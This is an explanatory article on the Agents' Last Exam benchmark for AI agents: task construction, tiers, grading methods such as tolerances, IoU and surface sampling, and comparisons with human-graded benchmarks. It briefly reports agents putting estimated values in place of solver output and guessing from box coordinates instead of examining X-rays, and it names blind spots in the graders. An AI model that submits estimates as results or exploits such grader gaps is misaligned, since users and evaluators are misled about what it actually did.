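# How the Agents' Last Exam Benchmark Grades and Scores AI Agents

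## What Agents' Last Exam tests and how a run works

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) is a benchmark that tests AI agents on professional tasks, such as simulating how plastic fills an injection mold or laying out a circuit board. An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act on a computer over many steps. For each task, the agent gets a machine with the necessary programs already installed. The agent works alone and saves its results as files. A grading program written for that task then scores the files from 0 to 1.

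A team led from the University of California, Berkeley released ALE in June 2026. The benchmark is based at the university's Center for Responsible and Decentralized Intelligence. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), an account of a talk by two of the benchmark's authors, describes ALE as a collaboration between the Berkeley center, Snorkel AI and more than 300 expert contributors. The paper that introduced the benchmark, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), acknowledges financial and credit support from the Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute, Snorkel AI and UniPat AI. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI, also publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark, and two members of the team that organized and carried out the project list the company as their affiliation.

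AI systems have mastered one well-known test after another in games, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, but their effect on economic output has stayed small. Sun and colleagues argue that this gap is largely a problem of evaluation. Researchers improve fastest at what they can measure, as they did in computer vision once they had ImageNet, a large set of labeled pictures. Finance, law, electrical engineering and manufacturing have had no comparable benchmark, and ALE is an attempt to supply one. The "last" in its name means both that an agent that passes should be ready for sustained professional work and that the tasks should be at the limit of what current systems can do.

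The benchmark can test only part of that argument. It can show whether agents complete this kind of work under exam conditions, but high scores would not settle whether a shortage of good tests held back the economic effect, since cost, liability and habit can also slow adoption.

### Size and coverage

ALE counts its tasks in two units, workflows and instances. A task workflow is one professional procedure with one grading program. A task instance is one runnable case of that procedure, with its own input and correct answer. In one manufacturing workflow, for example, the agent must produce the cutting path for a machine tool. This workflow has 18 instances, each with a different workpiece, and the same code grades all of them.

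Sun and colleagues put the total at 960 workflows and 1,490 instances. The workflow count is less certain because the paper also gives 960 as the number of instances that came from outside submissions, with another 530 commissioned by the team. One of the two uses of 960 may be a mistake. As of June, the team had released 150 instances, held 1,017 in a private pool and still had 323 waiting for quality control.

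The instances cover 55 subfields in 13 groups. The team derived 51 of the subfields from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks, activities and software of each occupation. It used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen the database's 1,016 entries for work that people do mainly at a computer and that ends in a checkable product. After the team merged variants of the same occupation, 117 occupation codes remained. The team sorted these by field, method and type of product into the 51 subfields, then added four for newer kinds of digital work that the official classification does not yet include.

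Every subfield has at least one instance, but the groups differ greatly in size. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* breaks down the revised public set of 122 tasks by industry. Business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine have 19 tasks each, almost half the set in total. Law has two tasks and the social sciences have one.

ALE is still much broader than its predecessors. Sun and colleagues sorted 16 earlier benchmarks into ALE's own 55 subfields and found that 13 subfields had no coverage from any of them. Using ALE's classification favors ALE somewhat, but a benchmark built from a few desktop programs or from open-source code would look narrow under any classification of professional work.

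### Agent, model and harness

ALE scores agents, each of which consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained AI system, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. It takes in text and usually images, and it produces text, which can include a request to use a tool. It cannot open a file or click a button by itself. The harness is the software around the model that carries out such requests, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

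A harness works in a loop. It sends the model the instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Long jobs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness also has to remove old tool results or replace earlier parts of the record with summaries. The loop ends when the model replies with a final answer instead of another tool request.

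Codex with GPT-5.5 is therefore one agent, and Cursor, another harness, with GPT-5.5 is a different one. ALE's tables list such pairs.

Professional work often needs both a command line, where the user types instructions, and a graphical program with windows and menus. Most of the leading harnesses were first developed for the command line. To compare them fairly, the ALE team gave every harness the same 14 desktop tools for actions such as typing, clicking, dragging, scrolling and taking a screenshot. For the few models that cannot process images, a second model with vision handles the screen.

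The team also wrote its own harness, ALE-Claw, to test whether a simple design could match the commercial products. It is a Python version of OpenClaw, an existing personal-assistant program, without parts that a single exam task does not need, such as scheduled prompts and plugins.

### One run, step by step

One task in ALE's hardest tier is a mold-flow analysis, which engineers use to choose tooling and process settings for plastic parts. The agent must open a prepared project in the simulation program Moldex3D, apply the given process settings, and run the filling, packing, cooling and warping analyses. It must then write the resulting pressures, forces, times, volumes and weights to results.json.

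This task, like every other, has a short program with three functions. The first, load(), declares the task before any machine is running. It returns the description that the agent will read, metadata such as file locations, and the computing resources that the task requires.

The second function, start(), prepares a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software on a rented server. It copies the input files and launches the required programs so that every agent begins from the same state. Most tasks run in Google's cloud on a machine with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, and tasks that involve 3D rendering or simulation can also have a graphics processor. The fixed starting state doesn't extend to the internet. Some tasks require the agent to go online, for instance to download public cancer data, and what it finds there can change from month to month.

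Each virtual machine has the same four folders:

| Folder | What it holds | The agent's access | In the mold-flow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | Material for the job | Read only | The prepared project, the process settings and a blank results template |
| software | Installed programs and the files they depend on | Can run the programs | Moldex3D |
| output | The deliverable, meaning the file or files that the agent must produce | Read and write | results.json |
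| reference | The correct output or table of correct values | None | Values from a completed simulation |

The agent now receives only the task's description and metadata. It can look at the screen, read the input files, run commands and, with many harnesses, search the web. It cannot open the reference folder, since that would amount to reading the answer key.

Most tasks, but not quite all, let the agent choose its method. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* explainer says that the agent may click, type, script or browse, and that the result counts, not the method. However, a music transcription task requires a screenshot of the score inside a notation program along with the music files. About a third of the public instances name a graphical program as the main tool, yet Sun and colleagues found that agents often avoided the graphical interface and worked through scripts and commands.

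A run ends when the agent stops on its own or reaches the five-hour limit. The experts who supplied the original projects spent days or weeks on them, but only 3.8% of the runs in the June results lasted the full five hours. When a run reaches the limit, the harness stops the agent and the grader scores whatever is in the output folder, so an agent that has saved usable work can still earn points. Runs that hit the limit averaged 20.7 points out of 100, against 33.2 for the rest. Runs on harder tasks time out more often, which explains part of the difference, but timed-out runs also scored lower within each difficulty tier.

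The third function, evaluate(), is the grader. It collects the deliverable, compares it with the reference or a list of criteria, and returns a score from 0 to 1. An empty output folder normally scores 0 rather than causing an error. When Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the mold-flow task, it found the right project and set up the simulation, but some values in its results file were estimates rather than solver output. The grader gave it 0.476.

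### The three tiers

In June, a single attempt by a leading agent cost $3 to $10 on average and took from tens of minutes to several hours. At that price, running the whole public set costs several hundred dollars or more, so the team divided the tasks into tiers that developers can run separately.

The Near-Term tier has 67 tasks that agents from early 2026 could partly complete. It is the easiest way to see whether a change to a model or harness has helped, because scores on these tasks can rise or fall. Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks chosen to cover every subfield. Last-Exam has the 38 hardest tasks. Most agents passed none of them in June, and Sun and colleagues recommend the tier for occasional milestone tests, not routine use.

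These numbers add up to 160, although the paper gives the size of the public set as 150 in some places and 152 in another. Some tasks probably belong to more than one tier, since the team calculates overall results over "distinct" tasks. Overlap would make sense because the team defined Near-Term and Last-Exam by what agents could do at the time, but Full-Spectrum as a sample across occupations, which happens to fall between the other two in difficulty. The "Near-Term" label therefore describes the agents of June 2026 as much as the tasks, and will become outdated as agents improve.

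In June the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, earned full credit on 24.0% of the public tasks. This result led to press headlines such as The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026), which put AI models below 25%. The top score has since risen to 38.2% on the original tasks, according to the archived leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and to 45.9% on the revised set.

### Different outputs, one scale

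Each of those percentages combines results from very different kinds of work. A toolpath is the route a cutting machine follows, and a bad one can ruin the part. A financial workbook is correct if its cells hold the right values. An orchestral transcription consists of a printable score and a file of pitches and timings, and an agent can get the notes right but the rhythm wrong. Two research reports on the same company can both be good without sharing any sentences.

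Most earlier benchmarks of long professional projects, including OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance jobs, rely on human experts to judge the finished work. Experts can judge very different products by a common standard of professional quality, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer cannot call them in after every change to an agent. ALE uses automatic grading instead, so each workflow needs its own grader to turn its particular kind of evidence into a number between 0 and 1.

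Tasks share a scoring range, but the same score can mean different things in different tasks. In a workbook task, 0.5 might mean that half the cells are correct. In a machining task, it might mean that much of the finished surface is close to the intended shape, even though no customer would accept the part. An average across tasks treats both results as equally successful. Whether that is justified depends on decisions made separately for each workflow about what the grader compares, how large an error it tolerates, and which mistakes reduce the score to zero.

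## How experts make a job checkable in advance

In ALE, experts decide what a good result must contain before any agent attempts the task. A grading program then applies that standard to every agent, and no expert looks at the agents' work. A mistake in the standard therefore affects every agent that attempts the task.

The standard can include a reference, which often comes from a project the expert has already completed, and tolerances, which set how far a result may differ from the reference and still count as correct. In the mold-flow task, each number the agent reports must fall within 1% of the reference value. That margin is reasonable because the task fixes the mesh, the plastic and the process settings, so two engineers who run the same solver should get nearly the same pressures. If a deliverable has several features to check, or no single correct form, the expert can also write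 a rubric, a list of separate requirements.

Experts can include even a professional judgment in the standard. In one radiology task, the agent receives nine chest X-rays on which two readers have drawn boxes around what they believe is atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue. For each X-ray, the agent must decide which reader's box is better. The hidden reference already lists the preferred reader for each case, so code can check the agent's choices. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 examined only a few of the images in detail, used rules of thumb for the rest, and scored 0.333.

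### The verifiability requirement

Sun and colleagues admit a workflow only if it matches real practice, would take an expert substantial time, and has a verifiable output. The first two criteria rule out toy exercises, such as applying a color filter to a video, but allow harder tasks, such as moving a running cheetah into footage of a race. The third rules out work that a program cannot grade, however realistic and difficult.

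An output is verifiable if code can check it and always gives the same result for the same file, or if an unambiguous rubric can tie the judgment to something observable in the files. The strongest check is a direct comparison with a reference. When an exact match is impossible, the judgment must still be based on something measurable. If a submitted task's only grading method is to ask an AI model whether the result looks right, the team reworks or drops the task.

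Sun and colleagues illustrate the rule with two examples. They reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because two designers could produce completely different role-playing games that are both good. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game, mota.exe, in RPG Maker XP, a program for building such games, because the copy can be checked against the original. A grader can feed both games the same sequence of player moves, then compare the maps, the characters' attributes and the events that the moves trigger. If a fight costs the player 50 health points in the original and none in the copy, the copy is wrong.

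In a June 2026 talk that Snorkel AI transcribed, Yiyou Sun, the paper's first author, presented this kind of redesign as one of two general solutions for work that seems hard to verify. The other is to accept a range of answers.

The redesign makes the task gradable but also changes what the task measures. Designing a game requires ideas about what players will enjoy, whereas copying one requires close observation and skill with the software. Copying is real work too, since studios do move old games to new engines, but an agent could do it well and still be a poor designer. The grading is still not fully deterministic, because the mota grader asks an AI model with vision yes/no questions about screenshots.

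### Five stages of review

An advisory committee of experienced practitioners guides the recruitment of experts who do the work in question every day. Each expert uploads a past project, and AI tools on the submission site help them specify the task description, input files, software, expected deliverable and method of evaluation. The method of evaluation is probably the least familiar part, because few professionals ever have to write down how a stranger could tell their good work from bad.

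In the third stage, reviewers give verdicts like those of an academic conference, ranging from "major revision" to "strong accept". Sun said in the Snorkel AI talk that "major revision" was originally called "reject" and was renamed to avoid discouraging contributors. A task marked "major revision" goes back to the expert, who can revise and resubmit it.

Engineers then build the task by installing the software, writing the grading code and doing a trial run. If they find a missing file or a gap in the logic, the expert gets an automatic email. This stage matters because an engineer who misunderstands the expert can write a grader that runs without errors but tests the wrong thing.

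Finally, a committee of experts reviews the finished task. They check whether the reference is correct, whether the grading bounds are too tight or too loose, and whether the agent has enough context to reach the required result. They also review the grading weights for different parts of the work. If they find a problem, the task goes back for changes.

These checks guard against different errors. If the reference is wrong, correct work loses points and an agent that repeats the expert's mistake gains them. Bounds that are too narrow penalize good work that differs slightly from the expert's, while bounds that are too loose reward careless work. If context is missing, the agent has to guess something the expert took for granted, such as which of two accounting conventions the client uses. The original expert is unlikely to notice the missing context because they already know the project.

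According to Snorkel AI, the team also runs leading agents on finished tasks before release to calibrate difficulty. These runs can expose a faulty grader, but only if an agent happens to produce work that triggers the fault. The procedure is thorough as described, but its error rate is unknown. Sun and colleagues report first-round verdicts for outside submissions, but not how often the final review found a wrong reference or a badly chosen tolerance.

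### When more than one answer is right

At the June talk, an audience member asked how ALE could grade toolpaths, since a cutting machine can make the same part by many routes. The answer in Snorkel AI's transcript describes several grading methods for different kinds of tasks.

For numerical answers, the expert can set an acceptance range. Any value inside the range earns full credit, even at the edge.

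For toolpaths, the grader checks that the tool doesn't collide with anything and that the finished part matches the reference shape. It doesn't compare the agent's route with the expert's, so any route that meets both constraints can pass.

When a task has a limited number of separate correct answers, the team keeps a pool of acceptable ones. This is the most fragile method, because if an agent finds a valid answer that nobody thought of, the grader will mark it wrong until someone adds it to the pool. Ranges and constraints describe properties of a good answer, so a grader that uses them can accept solutions nobody foresaw.

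None of these methods would work for the original game-design task. A dull game can satisfy every constraint that an expert is likely to write down, and no pool could include every good game. Other benchmarks grade this kind of work by having people look at the result.

### How human-graded benchmarks differ

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied finished deliverables. Other experts from the same occupation then read each request and ranked two or more deliverables without being told which came from a person and which from a model. The graders could consider structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, and nobody had to predict every feature of a good answer. The method also has no fixed ceiling, because stronger model outputs can replace the human deliverables as the standard for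 comparison once models regularly beat them.

The drawback is that each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. For the published results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, per model.

The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and another picked a winner. An automated grader reached 66% agreement with the experts at much lower cost, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat it as a full substitute for them. The blinding was also imperfect because Grok's work sometimes included the model's name.

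For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, along with the work a professional had produced for each. Three evaluators compared each agent's version with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They did not penalize the agent for a minor flaw if the professional's version had a similar one. The professional's work therefore served as an example of what a client would accept, whereas an ALE reference has to be correct.

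These evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, and the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. However, most of the work was easy to reject. The best agent in the October 2025 results succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and evaluators could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw. When they had to say which of two agents' deliverables was better, or call a tie, their agreement dropped to 56.9%, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on the main question to fall too as agents improved. The GDPval results fit that prediction, since the best model there already matched or beat the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons, and graders had to choose between deliverables that were closer in quality.

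ALE moves most of this expense to the beginning. Experts and engineers do the work once for each workflow, and a developer can then grade any number of attempts without hiring anyone. For most tasks, the same files will also get the same score next year. The drawback is that the grading loses a human evaluator's ability to notice unexpected problems. For example, a client would reject a floor plan with no door to the bathroom, but ALE's grading could miss the problem if nobody had put doors on the checklist.

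### What checkable tasks leave out

The main objection to this design is that requiring checkable output favors work whose answer somebody already knows. The organizers acknowledge this. In its guidance for contributors, Snorkel AI describes open-ended work with infinite valid outputs as "not suitable".

The effect is easiest to see in creative fields. The sample tasks that Sun and colleagues describe include matching a reference frame in a video task, reproducing the motion in a reference video in an animation task, and transcribing an existing recording in a music task. All three demand skill, but the agent doesn't decide what to film, animate or compose.

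A similar problem can affect the tasks that are accepted. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project in the Remote Labor Index but found them inadequate, because a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They give no figures for how often this happened. The problem is much less serious for a mold-flow analysis, whose deliverable is a set of numbers, than for a logo.

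The ALE team's reply is mainly about reliability. In the talk published by Snorkel AI, Sun argued that agreement is low when an AI model judges something truly subjective, which makes the results unreliable. Human judges would bring back the expense that ALE is meant to avoid. The team also maintains that redesigned tasks and acceptance ranges let the benchmark cover more work than one might expect.

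This is a good reason to leave open-ended work out of an automatic benchmark, but it means an agent could pass every ALE task without showing that it can design an original game. The claim that such an agent would be ready for sustained professional work is therefore too broad for occupations that depend on this kind of invention.

Benchmarks graded by people also leave out some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve teamwork or talking with a client, and files that its web-based viewer cannot display. GDPval excludes tasks that need proprietary software. ALE can include such software, and the grader can use it too.

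Checkable tasks also tend to come with clear instructions, which a colleague's request often lacks. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to an average of 42% of the original length, GPT-5's results got worse, partly because the model struggled to work out the missing context. ALE's reviewers make sure that each task gives enough context, which is fair to the agent but removes some of the difficulty of the job.

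Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) tried to restore that difficulty in *DAYJOB*. Their healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, some of them irrelevant. In one task, a clinician plans to send home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial paralysis, and asks the agent to check the lab results first. The records also mention neck pain and slightly slurred speech. The rubric requires the agent to question the diagnosis and recommend an urgent transfer, because the patient may have a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol answered that discharging the patient was reasonable.

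Experts wrote this rubric in advance, as they do in ALE, so some kinds of judgment are easier to check than the objection assumes. An expert can anticipate that a careful professional would challenge a false premise, and make this a condition of passing. Applying the rubric is the difficult part. DAYJOB relies on an AI judge to decide whether a document meets each criterion, while ALE uses code instead wherever code can check the work. The amount of open-ended work a benchmark can include therefore depends partly on how much its designers trust an AI judge.

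### Would a second expert get full credit?

A fair standard should give full credit to any competent professional who has the same instructions and files as the agent, not just to the expert who supplied the project. Sun and colleagues report no human baseline, so their paper does not show whether a second expert would pass nearly every task or, say, only 70% of them.

The best agent in June fell short of full credit on 76% of the public tasks. That figure includes the agent's own failures, but it could also include tasks that no outsider could pass because an instruction is missing or a tolerance is too narrow. Faulty tasks would distort comparisons between agents less, since every agent faces the same ones.

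For another benchmark, *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. They then had experts complete 96 of them from scratch, assigning each task to someone who had neither written nor reviewed it. This exposed a minor problem with the prompt, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10% of these tasks, even though they had already gone through several rounds of review. The team fixed the problems and made the same corrections elsewhere in the benchmark.

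The experts needed an average of 1.37 hours per task, or about 130 hours in all. ALE's projects originally took days or weeks, so the same exercise would take far longer. At two working days each, a fifth of the 150 public instances (30) would take 60 days of expert time. That is a lot, but not impossible for a project with hundreds of contributors.

Extra reviewers may not be a substitute. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), four people independently reviewed each of the everyday tasks for AI assistants. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files behind its decision. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed solely because they did not name the sources properly. The request asked for the sources, so the criterion is legitimate, but a person who picked the right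 restaurant and forgot to mention one file would also have failed. The 28.6% pass rate is a poor measure of how well agents choose restaurants.

A second expert's chances in ALE probably vary by task. They should be good in the mold-flow analysis, where the inputs are fixed and the solver does the calculation. They are less certain for the chest X-rays. That task exists because two readers disagreed, and a qualified radiologist might sometimes side with the "wrong" one. In the orchestral transcription, part of the grade depends on dynamics and page layout, and two skilled musicians could easily notate the same crescendo differently.

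## How code compares an agent's work with the reference

How a grader compares a deliverable with the reference depends on what the agent had to produce. Sun and colleagues describe five methods that need only code. A grader can check whether a short answer matches exactly, check the fields of a table, measure the distance between two shapes, replay a simulation, or run a program that the agent wrote. Two more methods, for images and free text, use an AI judge. Most workflows combine at least two methods.

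### Exact answers

In the snake_crackme task, the agent takes apart a small puzzle program, recovers a secret string, or flag, and saves it in a text file. The grader reads the file and normalizes the text, which usually means removing stray spaces and line breaks. It runs every candidate answer in the file through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length code called a digest. The same text always produces the same digest, while even a one-character change produces a completely different one. If a candidate's digest matches the stored digest, the answer is correct.

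With this method, the grading code doesn't have to contain the flag in readable form. Accepting several candidates does little harm because there are too many possible flags to guess. Exact matching is the main method for ALE's cybersecurity tasks, and some mathematics tasks use it too.

Exact matching works only if all correct answers are written the same way. One half can be 1/2, 0.5 or 50%, and a list of solutions can come in any order. A public task on classifying finite groups avoids this problem by requiring one standard form, so an agent that gets the mathematics right can still fail if it ignores that form. Exact matching also doesn't measure how close a wrong answer was, so an agent that works out an entire password scheme but mistypes the last character gets the same result as one that enters random letters.

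### Tables and tolerances

A 10-K is the annual report that a US public company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the sec_10k_financial_parsing task, the agent receives 100 of these reports as PDFs. It must extract financial figures into one structured file per report, save the passages the figures came from, and answer three questions that require comparing reports.

For tables and records like these, the reference is a manifest, a list of fields, each with its correct value and a tolerance. The grader looks up each field in the agent's work, gives credit if the value is within the tolerance, and combines the results.

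A tolerance can be relative or absolute. The 1% margin in the mold-flow task is relative, so a reported value *x* passes against a reference value *r* if |*x* − *r*| ≤ 0.01 × |*r*|. If the reference clamping force were 200 tonnes, anything from 198 to 202 would pass. A relative tolerance suits a task that mixes pressures, times and weights, because the margin scales with each value. But it is too strict near zero. If the reference is exactly 0, only 0 passes, so the expert needs an absolute margin instead, such as 0.01 millimeters either way.

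How wide the tolerance should be depends on why correct answers might differ. Two runs of a simulation can differ slightly for numerical reasons, but people copying a number from the same page should all get the same result. So one public task asks for exact values, in millions of dollars, from Apple's 2024 balance sheet. For a company with $300 billion in assets, a 1% tolerance would allow an error of up to $3 billion.

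Checking fields separately can miss errors in how they fit together. Suppose a company has assets of 100, liabilities of 60 and equity of 40. An agent that reports 100.9, 59.5 and 39.7 is within 1% on every line, but its liabilities and equity add up to 99.2, not 100.9, so the balance sheet doesn't balance. An accountant would see this immediately, but a grader detects it only if the expert included the sum as a separate check.

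If an agent reports every amount in thousands of dollars when the task asked for millions, all of its amounts are wrong by a factor of 1,000. A colleague could fix that in a minute, but the agent would lose credit for every amount. The score depends on how many fields are wrong, which can be a poor guide to the work needed to correct them.

### The chest X-ray task

The chest X-ray task combines exact matching with a tolerance for position. The agent gets the nine X-rays, the two readers' boxes for each, the readers' notes, and rules for filling in the results. It is supposed to inspect every case in MicroDicom, a viewer for medical images, then write three tables. The first gives the preferred reader and the final box for each case, the second logs the decisions, and the third records the final impressions.

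The grader first checks the format, and the work fails if a file is missing, a header is malformed, a reader name is invalid or a fixed label is wrong. The log and the impressions must then match the hidden references exactly, case by case. For the boxes, the agent must choose the reader whom the reference supports, and its box must overlap sufficiently with the "gold" box, which the reference gives as correct.

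The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ total area that the two boxes cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0. This task requires at least 0.50.

If two boxes each measure 10 by 10 units and one is 3 units to the side of the other, they share an area of 7 × 10 = 70. Their total area is 100 + 100 − 70 = 130, since the shared part counts once. The IoU is 70/130, or about 0.54, which passes. With a shift of 4 units, the shared area falls to 60 and the total rises to 140, so the IoU is about 0.43, which fails. The limit for a sideways shift is a third of the box's width.

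IoU depends on a box's size as well as its position. A box that completely surrounds the gold box passes if it has no more than twice the area. That limit is generous, but a stricter one would penalize ordinary differences in how people draw boxes, since the edges of collapsed lung tissue are often unclear on an X-ray. IoU also doesn't account for what the extra area covers, so a box that extends over the heart can get the same value as one that extends into the empty background.

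The overlap requirement is probably easier to meet than choosing the right reader, because the agent can copy the coordinates of whichever box it prefers. An agent that flipped a coin for each of the nine cases would choose the right reader 4.5 times on average, but would have only a 1 in 512 chance of getting all nine right. A perfect set of choices is therefore good evidence of skill, but four or five correct choices are almost no evidence.

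Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.333 even though it wrote all three files and covered all nine cases. Sun and colleagues trace the lost credit to the later cases, where the agent relied on the boxes' coordinates instead of studying the images. They do not break the score down further, so it could mean that the agent earned credit for three of the nine cases or that it got only one of the three files right.

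The grader would have given the same score to an agent that reached the same entries by careful study. In the June talk published by Snorkel AI, Sun said that agents on some biology tasks skip the 3D brain viewer, read the data files directly, and still pass. That shortcut can be sensible when the files contain the answer. But an agent can't tell from box coordinates alone whether a lung has collapsed, so an agent that relies on them is guessing, and some of its guesses will earn credit.

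### Three-dimensional shapes

ALE's machining grader compares the surfaces of the agent's finished part and the reference part, not the text of their files, because two files can divide the same surface into different triangles and have no lines in common. The grader measures the distance between the two surfaces at 10,000 sample points. The score depends on the share of points within 0.3 millimeters and the share within 2 millimeters, with more weight on the tighter limit.

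This measures overall shape well but small features poorly. If a bolt hole makes up 0.5% of the surface and the points are evenly spread, only about 50 of the 10,000 points fall on it. An agent could leave out the hole and lose very little credit, although nobody could bolt the part in place.

The direction of measurement also matters, and measuring in both directions is safer. Suppose the missing hole is 3 millimeters wide and 20 deep. The agent's part has flat metal where the opening should be, and every point on that metal passes the looser limit because it is within 1.5 millimeters of the hole's rim on the reference part. Points on the wall of the reference hole can be many millimeters from the agent's surface, so measuring from them makes the error much easier to detect.

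The machining grader also checks for collisions, but neither check measures how long the job takes. A toolpath that takes ten hours can score as well as one that takes two, though the difference would matter a lot to a factory.

### Simulated worlds

Sometimes the deliverable is a working system, such as a game or a model of a building, whose behavior matters more than the contents of its files. The grader runs the system with a fixed series of inputs, records the resulting state, and compares this record with one from the reference. The game-copying task described earlier uses player moves as its inputs. Sun and colleagues also give the example of parametric_energy_simulation, an architecture task.

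An energy simulation calculates how much heating and cooling a building needs, given its design, the weather and the hours when people use it. If the grader holds the weather and the hours constant, any difference in the results should come from the design. The agent can organize its model in any way, as long as the simulated building behaves correctly.

This method can miss errors because it tests only the behavior that the inputs trigger. If the inputs cover a week in January, a mistake in the window shades that overheats the building in July won't affect the score. Errors can also cancel out. A model with too much insulation and an inefficient heater might still predict the right annual energy use. Comparing results hour by hour makes this much less likely than comparing annual totals.

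### Programs

When the agent must deliver a program, a trained model or a data pipeline, the grader runs it on test cases the agent has never seen and combines the results. Without hidden cases, an agent could write a program that stores the correct answers to the visible examples.

In one public task, the agent writes a program that generates test inputs for a programming contest. Ten contestants' solutions, some correct and some faulty, are hidden from the agent. The inputs should expose the faulty ones, so the agent has to anticipate mistakes in code it cannot read.

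Hidden tests check whether a program gives the right outputs, but a program with correct outputs can still be hard to use or maintain. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, compares test results with a manual review of agents' code. The reviewers assessed whether each proposed change was ready to be added to an existing software project without substantial extra work. They looked for missing or incorrect core functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting problems, and other defects such as brittle or verbose code. Tests of a program's outputs mainly check for missing or incorrect core functions.

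Code can check some of the others. Standard tools detect formatting errors and measure how much of a program its tests cover. It is harder to write a check for clear documentation, or for code that will break as soon as somebody changes it. How much these qualities matter depends on the job. An analyst who needs a script once may not care how it reads, but a company that will maintain a program for ten years will.

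### Where the grading code runs

Most grading happens on the host, the computer that manages the benchmark from outside the agent's virtual machine. The host copies the deliverable from the virtual machine and runs the grading code. This works when the files are small enough to transfer and the host has the necessary tools. For example, checking the flag in snake_crackme takes only a few lines of Python, and a grader can read the cells of a financial workbook without opening a spreadsheet program.

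Sun and colleagues scanned the published grading code and found that 88.5% of the public workflows use the host. They prefer this because it makes the code easier to review, track across versions, and rerun on saved work.

The other 11.5% grade the work on the task's virtual machine, usually because the grader needs specialist software that is difficult to install elsewhere. The machining task needs PowerMill, a commercial program for planning and simulating toolpaths. After the agent finishes, evaluate() uploads three scripts to a temporary folder on the virtual machine. The scripts control PowerMill through its programming interface. They check the toolpath for collisions, simulate the cutting, and compare the surface of the simulated part with the hidden reference. They then print the result as structured text, which the host reads and converts into a score. These graders are not allowed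 to write to the output folder, so the agent's work stays unchanged.

The grader for the 10-K task also runs on the virtual machine, even though it doesn't need specialist software. It uses the Python installation there, but the agent's extraction files are plain structured text that Python could read on almost any computer. Grading on the virtual machine also creates a security risk, because the agent has just been in control of the same machine.

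### What determinism guarantees

A deterministic grader gives the same deliverable the same score every time. The score doesn't depend on a reviewer's mood or on which agent's work was graded before it. Snorkel AI calls ALE's tests "fully reproducible" for this reason. But an agent that attempts the same task again can produce different files and get a different score.

The grader is deterministic only if everything it uses stays the same. A new version of a simulation program might calculate a collision slightly differently. Random sampling can also change the results slightly. If a grader drew 10,000 new points each time and 90% of the surface was within tolerance, the measured share would typically vary by about 0.3 percentage points. Programmers can prevent this variation by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which points the program draws.

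Time is a bigger problem for a few tasks because their correct answers change. One asks the agent to recover a password that changes every half hour, so a correct file would soon be marked wrong unless the grader used the time of the original run. Another asks for a workbook on Tesla with live market data from Yahoo Finance. To grade that workbook again months later, the team would need a record of the values from the day of the run, or tolerances wide enough to cover the changes.

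Sun and colleagues also argue that anyone who has the agent's saved work can grade it again offline without paying to use AI models. They would also need the references, which the ALE team publishes as a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Access requires a login, acceptance of the terms of use, and manual approval. The input dataset is open to everyone but leaves out large or licensed software. A third package, the task data archive, combines inputs, software and references so that people can run ALE on their own computers, and it also requires approval. To repeat the machining grade, a researcher would also need a working copy of PowerMill.

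The restrictions are reasonable, since a public answer key would soon make the benchmark useless. But they mean that only approved researchers can independently check a score.

A deterministic grader also repeats any error in its reference. If the gold box in an X-ray case marks healthy tissue, an agent that chooses a better box will lose the same credit on every attempt. Averaging many runs reduces the effect of luck but does not remove this error. Setup mistakes can be just as consistent. Most ALE graders first check that all the reference files are present and return 0 if one is missing. This stops a faulty setup from inflating a score, but excellent work then also gets a 0, which looks the same as a real failure.

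Once somebody finds an error of this kind, the team can fix the reference or the code and regrade every earlier attempt without paying for new runs, as long as it has kept the agents' files.

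## How checks become one task score, and when partial credit is given

Most ALE graders run several checks on each deliverable, but evaluate() must return a single number. Suppose a toolpath shapes a part almost perfectly but drives the cutter into a clamp. The score could reasonably be 0.9 or 0, depending on whether the expert sees the collision as one flaw among several or as a reason to reject the whole job.

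### Four ways to combine checks

Sun and colleagues describe four scoring patterns, of which gate-and-score is the most common. A gate is a yes/no condition that sets the whole task score to 0 if the work fails it. Typical gates require that a file opens without an error or that a toolpath causes no collision, and some test whether the agent did the work. If the work passes every gate, the grader measures its quality on a continuous scale.

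A weighted rubric is a sum of several measurements, each multiplied by a weight that reflects its importance. The weights add up to 1, so perfect work scores 1.

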